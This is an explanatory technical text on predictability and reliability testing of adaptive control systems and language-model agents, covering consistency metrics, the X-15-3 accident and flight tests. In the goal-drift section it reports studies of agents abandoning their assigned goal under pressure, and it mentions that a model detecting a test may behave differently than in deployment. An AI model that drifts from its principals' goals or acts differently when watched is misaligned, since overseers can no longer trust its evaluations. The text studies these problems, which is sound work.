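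The horizon formula can also greatly underestimate how long a system stays predictable when it has fast and slow parts. In *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem*, Boffetta, Giuliani and colleagues studied a simplified atmosphere with small, fast movements and large, slow ones. Errors grew at a rate of 9.9 while they were tiny, but at only about 0.5 once they exceeded roughly 0.25, the size of the fast movements. For an initial error of 0.001 and a tolerance of 2.5, the standard formula gives a horizon of 0.8 time units, while using the appropriate rate for each range gives about 5.2.

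The finite-size Lyapunov exponent measures how long an error of a given size takes to grow by a fixed factor, such as 2. For a robot, it could distinguish fast-growing errors in its joint angles from slower-growing errors in its position in a building.

An average exponent also doesn't show how predictability differs between states. For the Lorenz system at its usual settings, Boffetta and colleagues report an average predictability horizon of 10.8 time units with a standard deviation of 1.8. At another setting, the average was 8.2 but the standard deviation was 4.4, so many forecasts failed much earlier than the average.

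In *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, Nasir and Zenati (2025) map the finite-time Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast nearby runs separate over a fixed number of steps, for each starting state. If the exponent never exceeds 0.05 per step within a region, the distance between two nearby runs that start there can grow by a factor of at most e^5, or about 148, in 100 steps. The runs will therefore stay within 0.1 of each other if their starting states differ by less than 0.00067. The bound assumes that the closed loop responds smoothly to changes in state, so it may not hold for a policy that picks from a list of actions, which can choose very different actions in neighbouring states.

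High values on such a map can be a good sign. Nasir and Zenati expect them around obstacles, where a safe policy steers nearby runs away in different directions. They also simulate runs from many starting states to find traps, places other than the goal where the system gets stuck. Runs that converge on a trap have a negative exponent, so the policy would look stable if judged by the exponent alone.

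The estimate can miss rare events. For each task and algorithm, the 2024 robot study ran three policies from 20 starting states each, with 1,000 steps per run, for a total of 60,000 steps. A fall that happens once in a million steps would have about a 6% chance of appearing in that sample, and a single fall would barely change the average.

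## Measuring the consistency of language-model agents on long tasks

To estimate a Lyapunov exponent, an assessor needs a way to measure the distance between two states and a starting difference small enough to follow. Text provides neither, since changing one letter turns "do not delete the old tables" into "do now delete the old tables", and a complete rewording can leave the meaning intact. Software can convert texts into lists of numbers and measure the distance between those lists, but two texts that are close by that measure can still lead an agent to take opposite actions.

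Convergence is also the wrong test for many tasks, because two runs of the billing agent might edit the files in different orders and both finish the migration correctly. Researchers therefore measure whether repeated runs all succeed, whether they produce the same errors, how far an agent departs from its assigned goal, and how accuracy per step changes as a task gets longer.

### Success on every run

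If an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task and its runs are independent, its chance of completing the task five times in a row is 0.8^5, or about 33%. Researchers call the chance of succeeding in all k runs pass^k.

An agent's average success rate over many tasks is not enough to predict how often it will succeed repeatedly on the same task. Suppose an agent always completes half of its tasks and completes each of the others 60% of the time. Its average success rate is 80%, and its average chance of completing a task five times in a row is 54%, compared with 33% if every task were equally hard. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a customer-service test in which GPT-4o completed 61% of retail tasks on a single run and 25% on all of eight runs. If every task had been equally hard, it would have completed only about 2% on all eight. GPT-4o must therefore have been very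 reliable on some tasks and poor on others, and an operator who identified the reliable ones could assign it only those.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, five times on each task. They used 165 general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing and files, and 26 customer-service tasks. One of their scores is outcome consistency, (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. It is 1 if every run has the same result and 0 if exactly half succeed. With only five runs, an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run scores 0.2 on average, so the score slightly overstates the consistency of erratic agents.

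Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and overall reliability improved only slightly over two years of new releases. The researchers had turned off random sampling in the models that allow it. However, rounding differences that depend on server load can still change a token, and later steps then build on different text. Across runs, the agents tended to choose similar types of action but in different orders.

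These scores also depend on the test. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the original 50 customer-service tasks because an earlier group had found errors in the other 24. A review, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), warns that agent rankings can change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the choice of judge.

### Consistent errors and random errors

An agent that makes the same mistake in every run needs a different remedy from one that makes a different mistake each time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by splitting error into bias, the error of the agent's average behaviour, and variance, the scatter of individual runs around that average.

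For coding tasks, they record a 1 for each unit test that the agent's code passes and a 0 for each that it fails. If the code passes a particular test in a fraction p of runs, its mean squared error on that test is

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. When p is 0.8, the error is 0.2, of which 0.04 is squared bias and 0.16 is variance. Variance is therefore 80% of the error, a share that Hägele and colleagues call error-incoherence.

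The researchers took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The variance share rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder tasks usually take longer, so they also compared runs of the same task. Runs with more actions than the median had a higher variance share than shorter ones, although their average scores were similar.

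Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Such accidents are easier to reduce if the agent can try again. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions over E attempts, variance fell in proportion to 1/E while bias stayed the same. But an agent cannot average over attempts once it has taken an action it can't undo, such as sending an email.

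### Are more capable models more consistent?

In the Qwen3 family, variance made up a smaller share of larger models' error on easy questions. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) argues that the measure itself can produce this result. On multiple-choice questions, a model that answers correctly in eight of nine attempts scores 1.000, the maximum incoherence, while one that gives the same wrong answer in eight of nine scores 0.125.

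The unit-test formula behaves similarly, because the variance share for a single test is simply p. The table compares three measures for a task with one pass-or-fail test:

| Success rate per run | Five successes in a row | Outcome consistency | Share of error due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 20% | 0.03% | 0.36 | 20% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.00 | 50% |
| 80% | 33% | 0.36 | 80% |
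| 95% | 77% | 0.81 | 95% |

Graham and colleagues applied four other measures, including how often two answers to the same question disagree, to three families of open models. On the hardest fifth of a general-knowledge test, all four measures fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family. This seriously weakens the claim about model size, but it weakens the finding about length less, because the longer and shorter runs of the same task had similar scores.

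Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task. The scoring may explain part of the pattern, since an agent that always fails gets a perfect score for outcome consistency.

Capability clearly helps when consistency is measured as success on every run, since this measure gives no credit for consistent failure. Khanal and colleagues tested agents on tasks that take a person at least two hours, and DeepSeek V3 succeeded in 79.8% of runs while Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 8.1%. However the failures are distributed, DeepSeek's average chance of three successes in a row must be at least 39%, and Llama's can't exceed 8.1%. A more capable agent can therefore be more dependable even if its methods vary more.

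Newer models look very consistent on short questions. Graham and colleagues asked 16 models, including Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, 175 questions, 20 times each. They chose clear questions with high stakes or obvious answers, so that a change of position was unlikely to reflect ambiguity or indifference. Depending on the model, all 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions. But the models used no tools, so this is weak evidence about long tasks.

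### Departure from an assigned goal

An agent can complete every step competently and still end up working toward a goal other than the one it was given. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines goal drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal. The billing agent would drift in this sense if it spent the day perfecting its test suite and never migrated the code.

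*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured goal drift in an agent managing a simulated investment fund. The agent had to either maximise profit or minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held, and each available stock served only one of these goals. It then received emails and news stories that pressured it to pursue the other goal but contained no order to switch.

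Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used the same simulation with a simpler score:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in goal stocks − money in conflicting stocks)/total budget

If the agent puts 70% of its budget into stocks that serve its goal and 30% into others, the score is 0.3. A score of 1 means it has put its whole budget into stocks that don't serve the goal.

Arike and colleagues tested four models from 2024, and all drifted to some degree. In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit and then return to cutting emissions. Drift increased with the length of the profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a phase of only 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in 240 runs. The agents were more likely to keep stocks they should have sold than to buy the wrong ones, so an assessor who checked only purchases would have missed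 much of the drift.

Menon and colleagues found almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure in newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Several continued in the same direction or recovered only partly, and only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across settings. How well a model followed the system prompt over a contradictory user message did not reliably predict how well it resisted drift.

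A model that detects signs of a test may behave differently than it would in real use, so a low drift score in a simulation does not guarantee low drift in deployment.

### Accuracy per step as tasks lengthen

If an agent completes each step correctly with probability p, independently of the others, and never repairs a mistake, its chance of completing H steps is p^H. Setting this equal to a target success rate s gives

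H = ln(s)/ln(p)

An agent with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error, and one with 99.9% accuracy has the same chance of completing about 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this calculation to argue that small gains on short tests can represent large gains on long tasks.

The next experiment tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. Each model was given a list that paired words with numbers. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total, without writing out any reasoning. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But accuracy on individual turns fell as the run continued, and even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors dropped below 50% within 15 turns.

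To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers. With an entirely correct history, models of over 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. Accuracy fell when the history contained wrong answers, and fell further as their share rose. Larger models were just as prone to this effect, which the researchers call self-conditioning. It resembles compounding error in imitation learning, except that the model's own text causes the later errors.

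Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. But reasoning did not fully protect the models that took over GPT-4o mini's fund. The reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually identified the right goal but still had trouble acting on it. The results may differ because a wrong total exists only in the text, whereas a bad investment stays in the portfolio until the agent sells it.

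Khanal and colleagues tested ten open models on 396 more realistic tasks in software, web research and document processing. Average success fell from 76% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52% on those that take at least two hours. The size of the decline depended on the type of work. Average partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 for software but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document processing.

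They report that success falls faster than a constant error rate predicts. Treating a long task as four short ones, they predicted a 33% success rate for Qwen3 30B and observed 22%. But the same calculation underestimates the success rates of eight of the ten models on long tasks. For DeepSeek V3, it predicts 74%, while the observed rate was 85%. A survey, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), reasonably treats independent, constant errors as a useful starting assumption that experiments have not confirmed.

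### Does drift keep growing?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift levels off. They had three open models play customers in simulated conversations, and measured drift as the KL divergence between each model's token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1 in the same conversation. Over about ten turns, the divergence fluctuated within a band and did not grow steadily.

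In a separate task, models rewrote a passage for eight turns while receiving requests that conflicted with their original instructions. The researchers fitted the change in D from each turn to the next as a + bD. If b is negative, high values tend to fall, and D should settle near −a/b. For Llama 3.1 70B, a was 15.5 and b was −1.05, so D should settle near 14.8.

This fit cannot show that anything pulls the model back, because independent random numbers around a fixed average would also give a b of about −1. In such a series, an unusually high value is normally followed by one closer to the average. For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, b was −2.44, which would multiply each deviation by −1.44 and make it grow, as the excessive gain did in the first section's worked example. Eight turns give only seven changes to fit, so this value may well be noise.

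The evidence supports a stable level of drift over about ten turns, but not over hundreds. In the fund simulation, agents drifted more after pursuing the temporary goal for longer, and some models drifted further after taking over a bad history. A drift score capped at 1 must eventually stop growing, even if the agent has abandoned its goal entirely. *The Horizon Gap* says long runs tend either to go well or to derail badly. If so, an average level of drift represents neither kind of run.

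### What reminders and checks can correct

An operator who cannot adjust a model's activations can still correct it through the text it reads. In the customer simulations, Dongre and colleagues restated the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7. This reduced average divergence by 6% to 12%, and another model's ratings of how well the replies fit the goal rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. But some models began to drift again after a reminder, and in the rewriting task the estimated level for Llama 3.1 70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7.

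Stating the goal more forcefully at the start also helps. When Arike and colleagues told agents that profit, or cutting emissions, was their "one and only goal", drift under pressure fell significantly in every model. This wording was not enough when agents had to change goals partway through. Menon and colleagues found that some apparent drift came from unclear instructions. For example, GPT-5-mini followed its goal consistently only when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks it already held.

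Checks against a stored plan have less support. In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026), an agent abandoned its plan at almost every step when the researchers removed the record of its commitments. But the agent completed no tasks in any version of the experiment, so the results don't show whether keeping to the plan would have helped.

Asking a model to check its own work can make it less accurate on long tasks. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recalculate the running total at each turn, Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the extra text filled their context and their accuracy then collapsed sooner. Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made mistakes in the check. Deleting older turns worked better, but only because the latest total contained everything the model needed. Khanal and colleagues let agents keep notes and showed them those notes at every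 step, but this did not improve results on long tasks for any of the ten models.

In a survival game, *ASIWorld* (2026) found that most agents eventually recovered from errors the game reported, but lost track of details when nothing prompted them. But even with long tool-use tasks, *ReflectPO* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B later corrected only 19% of its erroneous steps. An agent that errs on 1% of steps and never repairs an error has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps. Repairing 19% of its errors without lasting harm raises that to only 85 steps, while repairing 90% raises it to 693. Operators may therefore gain more from turning requirements into automatic tests that show the agent when it fails than from repeating the goal.

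Another option is to reverse an agent's mistakes. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's context and working environment together, so that the agent can return to an earlier point and try again with information from the failed attempt. This improved task success and partial progress on long engineering assignments. The method works only where the operator can restore the environment, so it cannot undo payments or messages already sent.

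Correcting an error also depends on noticing it. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested models as judges of other agents' steps, and their accuracy fell by 4 to 13 percentage points on the longest quarter of runs. Their accuracy at finding the first mistake, the point to which an operator would want to rewind, also fell on these runs, by 11 to 22 points. Checking more often catches errors sooner, but each check adds delay, which uses up part of the stability budget described earlier.

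## Testing an adaptive system before and during use

An adaptive controller can pass a test and then change in ways that would make it fail the same test. Before using such a system, a team usually simulates it under varied conditions, searches for the worst conditions, measures how much delay the loop tolerates, and runs trials on the real system with a simple controller ready to take over. The team then continues to monitor the system during use.

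### How many runs without a failure are enough

If a system fails in a fraction p of its runs and the runs are independent, its chance of completing n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. When p is 1%, this chance drops below 5% at 299 runs, so about 300 runs without a failure support a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. For other values of n, the upper limit on the failure rate at the same confidence is close to 3/n.

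| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

The team has to choose a column before testing starts. If it plans 299 runs and extends the test to 473 only after seeing a failure, a bad system gets two chances to pass. A good system can also fail the test. One that fails in 0.5% of its runs has only a 22% chance of completing 299 without a failure.

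A test result that limits the failure rate to 1% applies only to conditions like those tested. If 2% of real use falls outside those conditions, the system might fail every time there, so the limit on its overall failure rate rises to about 3%. Repeating the same test may also add no information. In a simulator with no other randomness, running each of ten gust patterns thirty times gives the same information as running each once.

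An adaptive system may also change between the test and its use. In the earlier example of parameter drift, a small constant push took about five days to raise the gain enough to make the system unstable. Three hundred one-hour runs would all succeed if the gain were reset before each one. Some tests therefore have to last as long as the system will run in service, or start with the gains at the edge of their permitted range.

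### Searching for the worst conditions

Random runs are unlikely to find rare failures. If one combination of conditions in 10,000 causes a failure, 300 random runs have a 3% chance of including one. A worst-case search instead scores each run, for example by how close the state came to a limit, and then tries conditions similar to those of the worst run so far.

The search has to vary several conditions together. In the first section's worked example, a gain of 0.6 keeps the loop stable at a growth factor of 1.5 with no delay, and at a growth factor of 1.05 with measurements two steps old. The loop diverges when the growth factor is 1.5 and the measurements are two steps old. Runs from the search can't count toward the 300, because the team did not draw them at random from expected use.

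Known counterexamples are useful test cases too. *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control* (Dobrokhodov, Kaminer and colleagues, 2011) describes flight tests of a small drone based on the Rohrs counterexample, in which unmodelled dynamics destabilised standard adaptive laws.

A simulation can also omit the part that fails. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how engineers studied an adaptive controller on computers and flew a similar one on an F-101 fighter before trying the controller with the X-15 rocket plane. New problems appeared as soon as they connected it to a full-size working copy of the X-15's cockpit, cables and actuators. The X-15's controls had much more slack than the F-101's, so the controller could raise its gain too far before the aircraft responded, which made the pilot's stick shake.

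Simulations with a pilot can show how a controller degrades. Pilots rate an aircraft from 1 to 10 on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 to 3 means that they achieved the desired performance and 10 means that they lost control. Xargay, Hovakimyan and colleagues, in *L1 Adaptive Flight Control System*, report a test in which the pilot had to bring a simulated airliner's nose to a set angle to the airflow and hold it there:

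| Loss of pitch stability | Rating with L1 adaptive control | Rating with conventional control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| 50% | 1–3 | 4 |
| 75% | 1–3 | 5 |
| 100% | 4 | close to 10 |

Xargay and colleagues call these results preliminary, because the tasks involved no training or repeats.

### Measuring the delay margin

A loop's delay margin is the extra delay it can take before it becomes unstable. For a fixed linear loop, an engineer can calculate it in three steps:

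1. Find the frequency at which a signal travels once around the loop and comes back the same size.
2. Work out how much further the signal could lag at that frequency before the correction reinforced the error.
3. Divide that lag by the frequency.

For the plant dx/dt = x + u with the controller u = −3x, the frequency is 2.83 radians per second and the spare lag is 1.23 radians, so the margin is about 0.435 seconds.

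An adaptive loop has no single stability margin because its gains change, so engineers also take measurements while it runs. *Flight Test of Composite Model Reference Adaptive Control (CMRAC) Augmentation*, by Gregory, Gadient and Lavretsky, reports measurements made in flight in September 2010 on NASA's AirSTAR, a remotely piloted model airliner with a 6.5-foot wingspan. Software delayed the control signals by 20 milliseconds and added another 5 milliseconds every five seconds until the aircraft became unstable. Meanwhile, a series of automatic commands kept the loop active.

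The conventional controller tolerated 70 milliseconds of delay, and the same controller with adaptation tolerated 65. The difference is one step of the test, so it shows only that adaptation did not reduce the margin by much. The model rotates 4.26 times as fast as a full-size airliner would, so 65 milliseconds corresponds to about 0.28 seconds at full size.

Better tracking can reduce a control loop's delay margin. In *Flight Test of L1 Adaptive Control Law*, Gregory, Xargay and colleagues widened the filter in an L1 controller so that AirSTAR could hold a precise angle close to a stall. The total delay the loop could tolerate fell from 146 to 116 milliseconds, as the theory had predicted. The aircraft's normal processing already took 21 milliseconds of that.

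A team should record the gains and the size of the movements with each margin, because a loop that tolerates a long delay in gentle flight may tolerate much less delay when its actuators reach their limits.

### The loss of the X-15-3

On 15 November 1967, the third X-15 broke up during its descent from the edge of space, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the only fatal flight accident of a crewed aerospace vehicle with an adaptive control system.

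The X-15-3 was the only one of the three X-15s with the MH-96 adaptive controller. The MH-96 raised its gain until the aircraft began to oscillate slightly, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation small. This made the aircraft respond nearly the same way at any speed and altitude, which was especially helpful on re-entry, but nobody had proved that the control loop was stable.

NASA found that the gain was often wrong. Pilot activity and electrical noise could push it too low. When large commands saturated the electronics, the saturation hid the oscillation the controller was supposed to detect, and the gain rose too high. The same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll. On two flights, pitch control used all their available movement, and the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll.

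By November 1967 the aircraft had made 64 flights without a fatal accident. Even if those flights had been independent and alike, they would have supported only the claim that the loss rate was below about 4.6% per flight.

Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give this timeline for the last flight:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | A B-52 releases the X-15 at 45,000 feet |
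| 10:31:07 | A motor in one of the experiments starts arcing and disturbs the electrical system for nearly three minutes |
| 10:31:28 | Adams reports computer and instrument warning lights |
| 10:31:40 | A planned wing-rocking manoeuvre exceeds its set angles, and the nose starts to drift right |
| 10:32:28 | Adams reports losing the pitch and roll dampers |
| 10:32:43 | Ground control tells him that he is on the right heading |
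| 10:33:05 | Adams takes manual control of the small rockets that steer the aircraft in thin air |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin in an inverted dive |
| 10:34:37 | The control surfaces begin to swing back and forth at their top speed, 26 degrees per second |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft starts to break up |

One cockpit instrument had two display modes, and Adams's responses suggest he misread which one was on. He was also supposed to disengage the MH-96 when he took manual control, but he evidently forgot. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, put the loss of control at 230,000 feet and near Mach 5.

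### The dispute over the cause

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the flight with a reconstruction of the MH-96. They modeled the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and went into a spinning dive, while the adaptive gain oscillated. They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller that has a stability proof and accounts for limits on how far the surfaces can move. With the same fault, the simulated aircraft completed its flight.

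They concluded that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with modern controllers, a claim that goes far beyond the one fault they simulated. They had no flight recordings from the accident, and their simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin. Their description of the actuators gives a limit on position but not on speed. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) develops the same argument that the interaction between the MH-96 and the aircraft might have led to the crash.

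Barshi and colleagues had telemetry from the flight, including a record of the MH-96's gains. They concluded that the arcing motor set off the accident and that the rapid swinging of the control surfaces destroyed the aircraft. Disengaging the MH-96 would probably have prevented the swinging. They also judged that ground control could very likely have saved the flight by aborting the mission when it saw clear signs of a malfunction.

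In 2017, Orr and Dennehy attributed the final oscillation to the interaction between the structural filters and an actuator with limited speed, and found that adaptation was not a causal factor. A structural filter stops a controller from exciting vibrations in the airframe, but it also delays the signal. NASA's 1971 report supports part of this account. The MH-96 needed such a deep filter that the added lag caused oscillations before the first flight, and the engineers had to lower its whole range of gains.

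An actuator's speed limit adds more lag, but only in large movements. Suppose the controller commands a swing of 4 degrees to either side once per second. The surface has to move at up to 25 degrees per second, which is within an actuator's limit of 26. A swing of 10 degrees would require up to 63 degrees per second, so the actuator would move at full speed all the time and fall about 0.14 seconds behind. A loop with a delay margin of 0.1 seconds could therefore pass every test with small movements and become unstable in a large one.

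The 2017 explanation of the final oscillation seems stronger because it includes the limit on how fast the control surfaces could move, which they were reaching. A fixed controller with the same filter and an equally high gain could have oscillated too. But NASA found that in each earlier loss of roll control the MH-96 had raised its gain above the stable level, so adaptation may have made such oscillations easier to start. Neither explanation accounts for the earlier spin, where the electrical fault, the instruments and the missed warnings matter more.

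The accident is a reason to test with the real filters and actuators in the loop, the gain at its highest permitted value, and large commands in pitch and roll together. In earlier X-15 simulations, the aircraft followed a small roll command closely, but a large one drove the actuators to their speed limit and made the aircraft slip sideways. Engineers knew about this problem early in the controller's development and kept flying, so a test plan should also state in advance which results will stop the programme.

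### Flight tests of modern adaptive controllers

AirSTAR flights add risk in stages. A safety pilot takes off by radio control, hands the aircraft to a research pilot on the ground, and can take it back with a switch. The research pilot can also change from the experimental controller to a conventional one, or to a direct link from the stick to the control surfaces with no feedback. The experimental controller runs on a separate processor, and another module protects the airframe from excessive loads.

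The L1 controller flew on AirSTAR in several campaigns between 2009 and 2011. *March ’10 Deployment*, by the Advanced Controls Research Lab, which develops L1 control, describes a flight of about 16 minutes, 14 of them under adaptive control. Software gradually reduced the aircraft's stability to neutral, where it no longer recovers by itself from a disturbance. At the end, two elevator segments also locked in place, but the pilot could still fly the planned pattern.

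In September 2010 the pilot had to line up with a simulated runway from 90 feet to one side and land within a marked box. Gregory, Xargay and colleagues report these ratings, where a lower number is better:

| Aircraft | No feedback | L1 control |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 3 |
| Neutrally stable | 10 | 5 |
| Unstable | not reported | 7 |

In the last two rows, the L1 controller also had only half its usual pitch control. A rating of 7 means the pilot landed safely but did not achieve adequate performance. Each rating is one pilot's judgement of one kind of landing. Turbulence made the degraded aircraft somewhat less stable than planned.

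The next stage was testing on a crewed aircraft. Calspan's Learjet can imitate other aircraft, including damaged ones, using feedback hidden from the controller under test. The Advanced Controls Research Lab's *Learjet* describes a week of ground checks, then two weeks of twice-daily flights with 16 imitated configurations, including a loss of control effectiveness and a shifted centre of gravity. The US Air Force Test Pilot School led the tests, and the pilots had experience with F-16s and B-52s.

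Cotting, Jeffrey and colleagues (2016) report in *Can I get L1 on?* that the L1 controller restored consistent and safe handling in all 16 configurations, without a system to identify the fault. This is broader evidence than the AirSTAR landings provide. But the testers chose the configurations rather than sampling them at random, so the results can't be used to calculate a failure rate in service.

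NASA's Learn-to-Fly project had a small aircraft learn its own aerodynamics in flight. *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (Snyder, Zhao and Hovakimyan, 2021) describes flights in which hidden feedback destabilised the aircraft just as learning began. The controller started with a model of a stable aircraft and had to control the unstable one until learning produced a better model.

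In two flights the aircraft was unstable in pitch. In the worse case, the human pilot could barely control it, even with the stick at or near its limits. The automatic system went through a couple of pitch oscillations, then recovered and followed its route. In a third flight, the researchers wanted a roll disturbance to double every half second, but their feedback made the aircraft only neutrally stable. For safety, they never let the automatic system fly a destabilised aircraft without L1 control, so the flights don't establish how much L1 contributed.

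The flights also fell outside the conditions of the stability proof, which required at least 2.15 seconds between changes of reference model. The controller got a new reference model with each new aerodynamic model, and the aircraft updated its aerodynamic model every 0.2 seconds. Snyder and colleagues point out that this minimum dwell time is sufficient for stability but not necessary, and that the models settled within a few seconds. A successful flight is evidence for that explanation, but a harder manoeuvre or a changing fault might keep the models switching for longer.

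Learned policies have since flown a full-size fighter, the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experimental controllers. From December 2022 to September 2023, they controlled it during 21 test flights, including close-range mock combat against a crewed F-16, with safety pilots on board. Even 21 flights without a failure would support only the claim that the failure rate is below 13%. Engineers also changed the software between flights, so the flights were not repeated trials of one system.

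### Monitoring in service

Once a system is in use, its operators can record how often it reaches an actuator limit, how far its gains have moved, how often the backup takes over and whether conditions still match those tested. Each measurement needs a threshold and a planned response, such as freezing adaptation or returning to the simple controller. On the X-15-3's last flight, ground control received erratic data and a report of warning lights, but kept telling Adams he was on course. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that the accident board recommended a heading display for the control room.

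Failures in service can also be used to test the original estimate. If the billing agent's true failure rate is 1%, it has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 jobs, so one failure does not contradict the estimate. Four or more failures would have only about a 2% chance and would be a good reason to withdraw the estimate. For an aircraft, a single dangerous failure is enough reason to withdraw it.

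### What the rules require

ASTM F3269, an aircraft standard revised in 2021, describes how to use runtime assurance to bound the behavior of a function too complex to verify fully. It is voluntary unless a regulator or contract adopts it.

In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to define the conditions in which a model will operate and to provide evidence about its data, training and performance. The guidance covers only models that stop learning before approval, so it would not apply to a network that kept training in flight.

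The US Food and Drug Administration allows some changes after approval if the manufacturer of a medical device specifies them beforehand. Under its 2024 guidance, a predetermined change control plan has three parts:

1. A description of the planned changes.
2. The methods for developing, testing and releasing them.
3. An assessment of their benefits and risks.

A manufacturer might plan to retrain an image-reading model for new scanners, as long as its accuracy stays above a stated level. The manufacturer can then make that change without a new application, but a change outside the plan may need one.

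A similar plan for an adaptive controller could specify the range of its gains, its fastest adaptation rate and the tests to repeat after each software update. However, repeated testing gives bad versions more chances to pass. A version that fails in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of passing the 299-run test. If a team tested twelve such versions in a year, the chance of at least one passing would be about 46%.
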